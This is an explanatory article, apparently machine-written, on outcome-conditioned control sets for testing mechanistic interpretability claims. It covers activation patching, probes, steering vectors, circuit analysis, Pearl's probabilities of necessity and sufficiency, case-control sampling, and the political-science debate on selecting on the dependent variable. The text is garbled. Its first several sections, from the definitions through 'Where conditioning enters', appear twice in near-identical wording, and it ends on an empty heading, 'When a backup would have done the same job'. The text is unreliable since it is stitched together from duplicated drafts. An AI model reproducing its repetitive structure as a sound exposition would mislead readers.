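# Outcome-conditioned control baselines for testing mechanistic explanations

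## What is a control set, and what does it mean to condition it on the outcome?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal representations and computations. Its results are usually mechanistic explanations, which are accounts of the internal process that led the model to some outcome, such as a correct answer, a refusal or a changed choice. To test such an explanation, researchers measure or alter something inside the model and compare the result with what happens with other prompts, other components or randomly chosen interventions. These comparison cases form the control set. Conditioning the control set on the outcome means keeping only the cases that also reached that outcome. This matters because a measurement that looks unusual compared with cases that had various outcomes can turn out to be common among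 cases that had the same one.

Most of this work concerns large language models. Such a model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and updates those vectors in a stack of layers before assigning a probability to every possible next token. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses "activation" for the vector at one layer and token position, and "residual stream" for the series of activations at one position across layers. A direction is a vector that a researcher can add to or remove from an activation. A feature is a direction or unit that seems to represent something recognisable, such as a language or a tone.

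### Five methods and their comparisons

Activation patching means replacing an internal activation with its value from another run and observing the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one activation with its saved value. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. The size of the shift can be interpreted only by comparing it with the shifts from patches at other layers and positions, so researchers normally patch each of them in turn.

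In probing, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from a model's activations. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked five open models whether sentences about sport were plausible, and had them reason in writing before answering. A probe on the activation just before the reasoning began could already predict the final yes or no, with an AUC between 0.81 and 0.96 depending on the model. (AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case; guessing gives 0.5.) But a model may hold information that it never uses, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. A probe can also succeed where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scan study whose standard analysis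 found apparent emotional responses in a dead fish. In the paper, a probe on the activations of a language model with random weights still told positive from negative film reviews better than chance. A probe's accuracy therefore needs to be compared with its accuracy on a network that has learned nothing.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Cox and colleagues subtracted the average activation on "no" prompts from the average on "yes" prompts, then added multiples of the difference at every token the model generated. This flipped many answers. In one run, the steered model justified its new answer by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But adding a large enough vector in any direction can disrupt a model's reasoning, and a model that is guessing on a yes-or-no question will change its answer about half the time.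 So they also steered with random vectors of the same length. At high strengths, these flipped around 50% of answers, and the steering vector flipped more.

An attribution method scores how much each part of the input, or each component of the model, contributed to the output. For the Colosseum prompt, one simple method swaps "Colosseum" for a neutral filler word and records how far the probability of "Rome" drops. The score is the difference between the model's outputs on two inputs, so computing it requires choosing the second input, called the reference. Attribution also needs the comparison with an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that saliency maps, which highlight the highest-scoring parts of an input, can still look plausible after researchers randomise the model's weights.

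Circuit analysis looks for a circuit, a subset of a model's components that carries out a task. In a toy case from Heimersheim and Nanda, the model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head, a component that moves information between token positions, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron turns the pair into "Prize". To test a circuit, researchers overwrite everything outside it with activations from other prompts and measure how closely the altered model reproduces the original's behaviour, which is called faithfulness. High faithfulness is weaker evidence for a circuit if other subsets reach it too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive searches of toy models that found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour.

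### Outcome, mechanism and control set

The outcome is the model behaviour to be explained, and it has to be narrower than "the output changed". *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested whether removing one direction from a model's activations would stop a certain kind of derailed response, and removed a random direction as a control. On the first half of the test items, removing the random direction changed the text of 42 out of 50 responses but had little effect on how many derailed. The count was 19, compared with 21 when nothing was removed and 9 when the tested direction was removed.

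The proposed mechanism is the internal event that the explanation relies on, such as a drop in a feature's activation or a head copying a name from one position to another. The researcher needs a separate criterion for deciding when the mechanism is present. The control set is the cases that the researcher compares with the one under study. A case can be a prompt, an intervention, a circuit or a reference input. Sorting cases by whether the mechanism is present and whether the outcome occurs gives four cells.

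| | Outcome reached | Outcome not reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanism present | What the explanation predicts | The mechanism was too weak, or something else cancelled it |
| Mechanism absent | Another route led to the outcome | What the explanation predicts |

Both awkward cells occur in practice. In *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), two almost perpendicular steering directions led a model to pick the same option in a two-way choice but give different reasons for it. Anyone who recorded only the choice would have thought the directions were equivalent. For the top right cell, suppose the outcome is failure at some task and the proposed mechanism is the loss of a particular attention head. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that become active when a researcher disables the usual one. In one study, these made up for about 70% of the loss, so the failure may not occur.

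An unconditioned control set draws on both columns of the table, so researchers can use it to test whether the mechanism is more common in the case under study than it is in general. An outcome-conditioned control set draws only on the left column, where every case has the outcome. Researchers can use it to test whether the mechanism is more common in the case under study than in other cases with the same outcome, but they can't tell from the left column alone whether the mechanism and the outcome are associated.

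### A thousand random directions

Suppose a language model answers "yes" to a question, and a researcher has a steering vector that changes the answer to "no". The researcher notices that a feature, F, falls whenever the vector is added, and proposes that the vector flips the answer by lowering F. As controls, the researcher adds 1,000 random directions to the same activation, one at a time, each the same length as the steering vector.

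| | Answer flips | Answer stays | All directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F falls | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| F does not fall | 4 | 946 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The fall in F looks unusual compared with all 1,000 directions, since only 5% of them produce it. But 36 of the 40 directions that flip the answer (90%) also lower F, so the fall doesn't look unusual within that group.

Both percentages are correct. The 5% shows that the steering vector does something to F that few pushes of the same length do. It doesn't show that the vector has any particular connection with F beyond flipping the answer, because the researcher chose the vector for flipping the answer and most random directions don't flip it. The 90% shows that a fall in F doesn't distinguish this vector from other ways of flipping the answer. That figure is fairly imprecise because it is based on only 40 flips (95% interval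 about 77% to 96%), but it is far above 5%.

F may still matter despite the 90%. It might be a shared pathway, with nearly every direction that flips the answer, including the steering vector, doing so by lowering F. In that case the proposed mechanism is right but not specific to the vector. Or F might be a by-product that tracks the answer the model is about to give, and so falls whenever the answer changes. The counts in the table could be the same in either case. The 14 directions that lower F without a flip don't distinguish these cases, since they may have lowered F too little to flip the answer, or they may have affected a by-product directly. It would help to apply the steering vector while holding F at its original value. If the answer no longer flips, the flip depended on F, and if it still flips, the vector has a route that does not need F.

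How far apart the two percentages lie depends on how many controls reach the outcome. Write *q* for the share that do. Then

share of all controls that lower F = *q* × (share among flips) + (1 − *q*) × (share among non-flips).

In the example, *q* is 0.04, and 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.015 gives the 5%. Real values of *q* are often larger. Across 20 pairs of features in *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026), random directions flipped 14% of answers on average, and the tested directions flipped 20%. If *q* were 0.14 and the other values stayed the same, the 5% would become 14%. If *q* were 0.72, it would become 65%, and conditioning would change the figure much less.

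The word "random" also needs a definition, because different ways of drawing random controls may not give the same *q* or the same 5%. *SteerCheck* (2026) draws its control directions in three ways: uniformly from all directions, from the eight dimensions in which the model's activations vary most, and by rebuilding the steering vector from its own data after flipping the sign of each example at random. All three give unconditioned controls, since none of them uses the outcome.

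### Where conditioning enters

Researchers do not always set out to condition on the outcome. Often it comes in with a decision they made for some other reason.

One such decision is which prompts to keep. Cox and colleagues steered only on prompts that the model had answered correctly, which makes sense if the aim is to move it away from a right answer. They ran the random directions on 50 test prompts without that restriction, so the two flip rates come from different populations of prompts. If the model's answers are less stable on prompts it gets wrong, they were easier for random directions to flip, and the reported gap is, if anything, too small. That is a guess, and a rerun on matched prompts would be better evidence. The study also excluded generations with no readable answer, which became more common as steering grew stronger, so the results at high strength cover only the generations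 that still gave a readable answer.

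## What is a control set, and what does it mean to condition it on the outcome?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal representations and computations. Its results are usually mechanistic explanations, which claim that a model reached some outcome, such as a correct answer, a refusal or a changed choice, through a particular internal process. To test such an explanation, researchers measure or alter something inside the model and compare the result with what happens with other prompts, other components or randomly chosen interventions. These comparison cases form the control set. Conditioning the control set on the outcome means keeping only the cases that reached the same outcome. This matters because a measurement that stands out against cases with mixed outcomes can be ordinary among cases that share the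 outcome being explained.

Most of this work concerns large language models. Such a model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It revises these vectors in a stack of layers, then assigns a probability to every possible next token. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses "activation" for the vector at one layer and token position, and "residual stream" for the series of activations at one position across layers. A direction is a vector that a researcher can add to an activation or remove from it. A feature is a direction or unit that seems to stand for something recognisable, such as a language or a tone.

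### Five methods and their comparisons

Activation patching means replacing one of a model's internal activations with its value from another run and observing the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one activation overwritten by the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. The size of the shift can be interpreted only by comparing it with the shifts from patches at other layers and positions, so researchers normally sweep through all of them.

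A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked five open models whether sentences about sport were plausible, and had them write out their reasoning before answering. A probe on the activation just before the reasoning began could predict the final yes or no with an AUC between 0.81 and 0.96, depending on the model. (AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case; guessing gives 0.5.) But *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a model may hold information it never uses. A probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scan study whose standard analysis found apparent emotional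 responses in a dead fish, reports that a probe on a language model with random weights still told positive from negative film reviews with some accuracy. Researchers therefore need to compare a probe's score with its score on an untrained network.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Cox and colleagues took the average activation on "yes" prompts, subtracted the average on "no" prompts, and added multiples of the difference at every token the model generated. This flipped many answers, and in one run the steered reasoning included the false premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But adding a large enough vector in any direction can disrupt a model's reasoning, and a model reduced to guessing on a yes-or-no question will change its answer about half the time. To control for this, they also steered with random vectors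 of the same length. At high strengths, the random vectors flipped around 50% of answers, and the difference vector flipped more.

An attribution method scores how much each part of the input, or each component of the model, contributed to the output. One simple method, applied again to the Colosseum prompt, swaps "Colosseum" for a neutral filler word and records how far the probability of "Rome" drops. The score compares two inputs, so computing it requires choosing the second one, the reference. Attribution also needs the comparison with an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that saliency maps, which highlight the highest-scoring parts of an input, can stay visually plausible after researchers randomise the model's weights.

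Circuit analysis looks for a subset of a model's components that carries out a task. In a toy case from Heimersheim and Nanda, the model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head, a component that moves information between token positions, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron turns the pair into "Prize". To test a circuit, researchers replace the activations outside it with activations from other prompts and measure how closely the result matches the full model's behaviour, which is called faithfulness. High faithfulness is weaker evidence for a circuit if other subsets achieve it too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive searches of toy models that found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour.

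### Outcome, mechanism and control set

The outcome is the model behaviour that needs explaining, and it has to be narrower than "the output changed". *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed one direction from a model's activations to test whether this would stop a certain kind of derailed response, and removed a random direction as a control. On the first half of the test items, removing the random direction changed the text of 42 out of 50 responses, but 19 of the 50 derailed, compared with 21 when nothing was removed and 9 when the tested direction was removed. Removing the random direction therefore had almost no effect on the outcome, even though it changed most of the responses.

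The proposed mechanism is the internal event that the explanation describes, such as a feature's activation falling or a head copying a name from one position to another. The researcher needs a separate criterion for deciding whether the mechanism is present. The control set is the set of cases that the researcher compares with the case under study. A case can be a prompt, an intervention, a circuit or a reference input. Sorting cases by whether the mechanism is present and whether the outcome occurs gives four cells.

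| | Outcome reached | Outcome not reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanism present | What the explanation predicts | The mechanism was too weak, or something else cancelled it |
| Mechanism absent | Another route led to the outcome | What the explanation predicts |

Both awkward cells occur in practice. In *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), two steering directions almost exactly at right angles led a model to choose the same option in a two-way choice, but the model gave different reasons in each case. Anyone who recorded only the choice would have thought the directions were equivalent. For the top right cell, suppose the outcome is failure at a task and the proposed mechanism is the loss of a particular attention head. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that become active when a researcher disables the usual one. In one study the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so the failure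 may not occur.

An unconditioned control set draws on both columns of the table, so a researcher can use it to test whether the mechanism is more common in the case under study than it is in general. An outcome-conditioned control set draws only on the left column, where every case has the outcome. A researcher can use it to test whether the mechanism is more common here than in other cases with the same outcome, but not whether the mechanism and the outcome are associated, because that would require cases without the outcome.

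### A thousand random directions

In an invented example, a language model answers "yes" to a question. A researcher has a steering vector that changes the answer to "no" and notices that the vector also lowers a feature, F. The proposed mechanism is that the vector changes the answer by lowering F. As controls, the researcher adds 1,000 random vectors of the same length as the steering vector to the same activation, one at a time.

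| | Answer flips | Answer stays | All directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F falls | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| F does not fall | 4 | 946 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The fall in F looks unusual when compared with all 1,000 directions, because only 5% of them lower F. But 36 of the 40 directions that flip the answer (90%) also lower F, so the fall does not look unusual among those.

Both percentages are correct. The 5% shows that the steering vector affects F in a way that few pushes of that length do. It cannot show that the vector has any particular connection with F beyond flipping the answer, because the researcher chose the vector for flipping the answer and most of the random directions do not flip it. The 90% shows that a fall in F does not distinguish this vector from other ways of flipping the answer. That figure is fairly imprecise because it comes from only 40 flips, but its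 95% interval, about 77% to 96%, is far above 5%.

F may still matter despite the 90%. It might be a shared pathway, where nearly every direction that flips the answer, including the steering vector, does so by lowering F. The proposed mechanism would then be right but not specific to the vector. Or F might be a by-product that tracks the answer the model is about to give, and so falls whenever the answer changes. The counts in the table could be the same in both cases. The 14 directions that lower F without a flip don't settle it, because they may have lowered F too little to flip the answer, or they may have acted directly on a by-product. Applying the steering vector while holding F at its original value would help. If the answer no longer flips, the flip depended on F. If it still flips, the vector has a route that doesn't need F.

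How far apart the two percentages lie depends on how many controls reach the outcome. Write *q* for the share that do. Then

share of all controls that lower F = *q* × (share among flips) + (1 − *q*) × (share among non-flips).

In the example, *q* is 0.04, and 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.015 gives the unconditioned figure of 5%. Real values of *q* are often larger. Across 20 pairs of features in *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026), random directions flipped 14% of answers on average, and the tested directions flipped 20%. With *q* at 0.14 and the other values unchanged, the unconditioned figure rises to 14%. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), up to 72% of random directions had a consistent effect of some kind on a model's output. At that *q*, the unconditioned figure would be 65%, and conditioning would change the figure much less.

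The word "random" also needs a definition. *SteerCheck* (2026) draws its control directions in three ways: uniformly from all directions, from the eight dimensions in which the model's activations vary most, and by rebuilding the steering vector from its own data after flipping the sign of each example at random. None of these methods uses the outcome, so all three give unconditioned controls, but they would not necessarily give the same *q*. One random direction is also not enough. The single random direction in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) lowered the rate of the behaviour under study by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the strengths tested, but another draw might have had no effect.

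### Where conditioning enters

Researchers do not always set out to condition on the outcome. Often it comes in with a decision they made for some other reason.

One such decision is which prompts to keep. Cox and colleagues steered only on prompts that the model had answered correctly, which makes sense if the aim is to push a model off a right answer. They ran the random directions on 50 test prompts without that restriction, so the two flip rates come from different sets of prompts. If answers are easier to flip on prompts the model gets wrong, which is plausible, the random directions' flip rate is inflated and the reported gap is too small.

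Researchers also decide which interventions to keep. *Many Are My Names* looked for features that shape a language model's persona, and kept a feature only if steering with it had a consistent effect. The study applied the same filter to 50 random directions at each of three layers, and 36, 30 and 20 passed. The random directions that passed are an outcome-conditioned control set, where the outcome is a consistent effect of some kind. The real features still differed from this set, since no random direction at any layer brought out the model's Assistant persona. Cox and colleagues similarly conditioned on the outcome by classifying the written reasoning only of runs in which steering had produced a wrong answer. They found invented premises that supported the new answer, and argue that a model whose reasoning had collapsed would not produce them. A matching sample of answers flipped by random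 directions would strengthen the argument, since invented premises may accompany most flipped answers.

The strength of the controls also matters. The usual choice is a norm-matched control, a direction with the same length as the tested one, but directions of equal length can have different effects. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026), perturbations that flipped a vision-language model's answer moved its activations about as far as perturbations that did not (15.2 against 15.6 on average), but in a different direction. Norm matching therefore does not ensure that the controls reach the outcome. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared a task's steering vector with four other directions of equal length. In a Llama model, the task's vector had 0.82 of the reference effect, and none of the others had more than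 0.09. In a Qwen model, three of the others scored between 0.61 and 0.67, higher than the task's own vector at 0.54.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) objects that norm matching equates the size of perturbations but not the damage they do, and proposes random directions scaled to cause the same disruption downstream. These effect-matched controls may not reach the outcome either. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) scaled random directions until they disturbed the model's output probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector did, but they moved the target behaviour by close to zero on average, compared with 0.124 for the vector. Scaling makes a control set outcome-conditioned only when the matched effect is the outcome itself, as when a researcher scales up each random direction until the answer flips.

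The choice of reference input is the least obvious of the four. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching traces only the difference between two prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" reveals the components that tell Merkel from Biden, but not the components that make the answer a country, because both prompts need them. An attribution score for "Angela Merkel" with "Joe Biden" as the reference also misses those components, while a reference made of random words would capture them. The Biden prompt is an outcome-conditioned control if the researcher stated the outcome as naming a country, but not if they stated it as the answer "Germany".

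## Which claims need controls that also reach the outcome?

The same runs can support different claims about a mechanism, and only some of those claims need outcome-conditioned controls. In the table below, M is the proposed mechanism, and a success is any case that reaches the outcome, even if the outcome is a refusal or a wrong answer.

| Claim | Comparison | Cases to keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
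| M raises the chance of the outcome | Success rate with M switched on, minus success rate with M switched off | Successes and failures |
| This case reached the outcome through M, unlike other routes | How often M is present among cases that reached the outcome | Successes only |
| M is more than a by-product of the outcome | Both of these, plus an intervention on M within the successes | Successes and failures |

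In symbols, the difference in success rates is

P(Y = 1 | do(M = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(M = 0)),

where Y = 1 means that the outcome occurred and do(M = 1) means that the researcher switched M on, whatever the model would have done by itself. The failures have to stay in. If the researcher keeps only successes, both probabilities become 1 and the difference is zero, whatever M does.

An average effect of this kind can't show how a particular case came about. *Mediated probabilities of causation* (Rubinstein, Cuellar and Malinsky, 2024) gives the example of a herbicide. A population study may show that the herbicide causes a cancer in general, but not how likely it is that the herbicide, rather than smoking, caused one patient's cancer. The claim that a steering vector flipped an answer by lowering feature F, unlike other flips, is also about a particular case. The relevant figure in the example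 of the thousand random directions is therefore the 90%, not the 5%.

A by-product will be present in nearly every success, but switching it on or off won't change the success rate. Forcing a direction on can also produce the outcome even though the direction plays no part in ordinary successes. So to show that M is more than a by-product, the researcher has to establish that M can affect the outcome and is present when it occurs, then remove M from successful runs to see whether they depended on it.

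Published claims often go further than the comparison behind them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) annotates 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers using Judea Pearl's scale, which separates associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. Roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. For example, papers commonly described activation patching results, which are averages over prompts, with words like "encodes" or as "the circuit". The annotators judged a claim's strength largely by its verbs, so some of the gap may come from loose conventions in wording.

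### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

Many counterfactual claims about a single case are claims that M was necessary for the outcome, or that it would have been sufficient. Pearl (1999) formally defined both ideas in *Probabilities of causation*, starting from the legal rule that a plaintiff should win if it is "more probable than not" that the defendant's action caused the damage.

The probability of necessity (PN) concerns cases where M was present and the outcome occurred. It is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without M. The probability of sufficiency (PS) concerns cases where M was absent and the outcome did not occur, and it is the probability that adding M would have produced the outcome. If Y₁ is the result a case would have with M on and Y₀ the result it would have with M off, then

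PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | M = 1, Y = 1)

PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | M = 0, Y = 0).

The probability of both, PNS, is the share of all cases that would succeed with M and fail without it.

PN is therefore defined over successes and PS over failures. A researcher who keeps only the prompts that a model answers correctly with M in place can still measure PN, but not PS. Restoring M after removing it will appear to work every time, because those prompts were chosen for success with M in place.

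Interpretability researchers usually use "necessary" and "sufficient" slightly differently. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a component is necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) similarly calls a circuit necessary if ablating it removes the behaviour. These are all-or-nothing conditions, whereas PN and PS are probabilities. A high PS is also easier to achieve than this kind of sufficiency, because the rest of the model keeps running when the researcher adds M, so a mechanism could have a PS close to 1 and still be unable to do the task alone.

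Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a reissue of a paper from 2000, showed when success rates are enough to calculate these quantities. The simplest formulas need two assumptions. Exogeneity means that nothing confounds M and the outcome, so that cases with M would have responded to its presence or absence in the same way as cases without it. Monotonicity means that M never prevents the outcome in any case. Write *p*₁ for the success rate with M and *p*₀ for the rate without it. Then

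PNS = *p*₁ − *p*₀

PN = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

PS = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀).

Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of prompts with M and 30% without it. PNS is 0.60, PN is 0.60/0.90 = 0.67, and PS is 0.60/0.70 = 0.86. Adding M would turn most of the failures without it into successes, but a third of the successes with M would have happened without it.

Splitting 100 prompts by how they respond to M shows why the monotonicity assumption is needed. In both columns below, 90 prompts succeed with M and 30 succeed without it.

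| Type of prompt | M never does harm | M does as much harm as the rates allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeds with or without M | 30 | 20 |
| Succeeds only with M | 60 | 70 |
| Succeeds only without M | 0 | 10 |
| Always fails | 10 | 0 |
| PN | 60/90 = 0.67 | 70/90 = 0.78 |
| PS | 60/70 = 0.86 | 70/70 = 1.00 |
| PNS | 0.60 | 0.70 |

If monotonicity fails, the two success rates give only ranges: 0.67 to 0.78 for PN, 0.86 to 1.00 for PS and 0.60 to 0.70 for PNS. The formulas for PN and PS give the lower ends of their ranges. Tian and Pearl proved that bounds of this kind are sharp, so no analysis of the same rates can narrow them without a further assumption. The ranges are narrow here because the rates are so far apart. With success rates of 0.60 and 0.40, PN could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1. Monotonicity is a strong assumption for a steering vector, which may well correct some answers and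 spoil others.

The estimate of PN can be further off when exogeneity fails. Switching M on and off at random guarantees exogeneity, but only recording which runs had M does not. Suppose M appears on half the prompts, mostly easy ones, and the recorded success rates are again 0.90 with M and 0.30 without it, so the model succeeds on 60% of prompts overall. The researcher then removes M from every prompt, and the model still succeeds on 50%. Removing M lowers the number of successes per 100 prompts by 10, and 45 of the original successes had M, so PN is 10/45 = 0.22 under monotonicity, not 0.67. Without monotonicity, it lies between 0.22 and 0.33.

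Confounding can also hide a necessary cause. Tian and Pearl describe an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients who took the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who did not, and the formula for PN gives only 0.125. But when patients chose for themselves, terminally ill patients avoided the drug, and 2 in 1,000 users died compared with 28 in 1,000 non-users. If half the patients are users, the deaths among non-users amount to 14 per 1,000 patients overall. The trial found the same death rate when nobody took the drug, so none of the users would have died without it, and PN is 1.

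### Running the same prompt twice

Researchers can run a model on the same prompt with M on and then with M off, whereas doctors can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug. If the model always picks its most probable token, each pair of runs shows which of the four types the prompt belongs to. Researchers can then calculate PN by counting what share of the prompts that succeed with M fail without it, and they don't need to assume monotonicity. Joshi and colleagues point out that such a counterfactual still depends on what the researcher holds fixed when removing M, which matters a great deal if other components can react.

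Models often sample their tokens at random, so the same prompt may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, work out what PN and PS mean when the randomness is part of the mechanism. If the cases have no hidden differences, PN is the chance of failure without M and PS is the chance of success with it. If the success rate is 0.90 with M and 0.30 without it, PN is 0.70, PS is 0.90 and PNS is 0.63, all inside the ranges above. Real prompts differ in difficulty, so a researcher would have to sample each prompt many times with M on and off. PN is then the average over prompts of (success rate with M) × (failure rate without M), divided by the average success rate with M.

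### Sampling by outcome

Some outcomes are too rare to study by sampling prompts at random. If a model gives a certain harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000, almost none of the prompts in a random sample will produce it. Epidemiologists have the same problem with rare diseases, so they use case-control studies. They recruit people with the disease and people without it separately, then compare what proportion of each group had some exposure.

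Suppose a researcher has 1,000 runs with M and 1,000 without, with the same success rates as before, and keeps one in ten of the successes and half of the failures.

| | M present | M absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome reached | 900, of which 90 kept | 300, of which 30 kept |
| Outcome not reached | 100, of which 50 kept | 700, of which 350 kept |

Success rates in the sample are now wrong, at 90/140 (64%) with M and 30/380 (8%) without it. The odds ratio, which is the odds of success with M divided by the odds of success without it, is unchanged. It is (900 × 700)/(300 × 100) = 21 in the full data and (90 × 350)/(30 × 50) = 21 in the sample. The sampling fractions cancel because each one multiplies both counts in its outcome group. Kerr, Greenland and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies*, stress that this works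 only if selection within each outcome group does not depend on the exposure, which here is M. A researcher who discards failures with garbled output would break this condition if M makes garbled output more likely.

Reading the odds ratio as causal takes further assumptions. *Identification of causal effects in case-control studies* requires, among other things, that exposed and unexposed subjects are comparable after accounting for their initial characteristics. The odds ratio of 21 also differs from the ratio of success rates, which is 0.90/0.30 = 3. The two ratios are close only when the outcome is rare. Under the two simplifying assumptions, PN equals 1 minus the inverse of the ratio of success rates, so using 21 in that formula by mistake would give 0.95 instead of 0.67.

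The researcher can get the ratio of rates directly by comparing the successes with a sample of all runs, whatever their outcome, instead of with the failures. M was present in 900 successes and absent in 300, so its odds among successes are 3 to 1. Its odds across all runs are 1 to 1, so the ratio is 3. In the terms used here, this places an unconditioned control set next to an outcome-conditioned one. *Collapsibility in case-control studies* (Pearce, 2026) shows how much the choice of controls can matter, using an invented group of 40,000 people. Controls taken from those who stayed healthy give a ratio of 2.43, and controls taken from everyone give 2.00. The odds ratio also changes from 2.43 to 2.50 after adjustment for sex, even though sex is not a confounder. Similarly, splitting prompts by difficulty could shift an odds ratio for M, although M is equally common on easy and hard prompts.

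A sample of successes alone can't provide any of these ratios. It would show only that 75% of successes had M. If 12.5% of failures had it, as in the table, the odds ratio is 21. If 75% of failures had it, the ratio is 1 and M has no association with the outcome. If 90% did, the ratio is one third and M is associated with failure. However, *Method to estimate relative risk using exposed proportion and case group data* recovers the ratio of rates from the cases and the proportion of the whole population that was exposed. A researcher who already knows how often M occurs across all runs can do the same, although this still relies on a comparison with runs that weren't selected by outcome.

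### The dispute over selecting on the dependent variable

Political scientists have argued for decades about explaining an event by studying only places where it happened, which they call selecting on the dependent variable. Geddes (1990) criticised the practice in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. One example was the theory that repressing trade unions helps poor countries grow. Its supporters had studied fast growers such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, and found repression in all of them. Geddes scored developing countries for repression on a four-point scale and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries, most of which grew quickly, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In the much larger sample that included slow growers, where repression was also common, it accounted for 7%, and the slope was slightly negative.

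Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, the Portuguese translation of a 1998 article, replied that whether the criticism holds depends on the claim being tested. To test whether a state crisis is sufficient for revolution, researchers should collect crises and look for any that passed without a revolution. To test whether a crisis is necessary, they should collect revolutions and look for any that happened without a crisis. A crisis without a revolution doesn't contradict the claim of necessity, so a sample of revolutions alone is a fair test of it.

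Dion also calculated how many cases such a test needs. Two hypotheses start at even odds: that every revolution follows a crisis, and that only half do. One revolution that follows a crisis raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.67, four in a row raise it to 0.94, and five take it past 0.95. If the alternative is instead that 90% of revolutions follow a crisis, it takes nearly 30 in a row to pass 0.95. In a language model, some components are active in every run, so finding them active in every success is not evidence that they affect the outcome.

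The two readings lead to different conclusions from the same data. Geddes had tested the sociologist Theda Skocpol's account of revolutions against Latin American history, using defeat in war as the sign of a state in crisis. Five defeats were not followed by revolution, and one, Bolivia's, was. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without a defeat. The five defeats without revolution refute the claim that crisis is sufficient for revolution, and Mexico and Nicaragua refute the claim that it is strictly necessary, unless a looser definition of crisis includes them. But *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004) points out that the data support a weaker claim, that crisis raises the chance of revolution. One defeat in six was followed by revolution, compared with only two of the many cases without a defeat. Comparing these probabilities requires cases without a revolution, and Skocpol's own study had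 too few of them.

Seawright (2002), in *Testing for Necessary and/or Sufficient Causation*, went further, arguing that every case in a properly defined population is informative, even for a claim of necessity. In a reanalysis of two well-known studies, sampling from all cases gave more confidence in the hypothesis than sampling only from cases with the outcome. The reason is easiest to see in cases without the supposed necessary condition. Any of them could have refuted the claim by reaching the outcome, so each one that did not is a test the claim has passed.

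For language models, Seawright's advice is usually the better guide, because failures are no harder to collect than successes. A successes-only sample is still a quick way to reject a claim. In the example of random directions, 4 of the 40 flips happened without a fall in F, which is enough to show that F does not have to fall, without checking any of the 960 directions that didn't change the answer. But such a sample can't confirm necessity in the causal sense. M passes Dion's test if it is present in every success, even if it is only a by-product, whereas PN depends on what would happen to those successes without M.

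### When a backup would have done the same job

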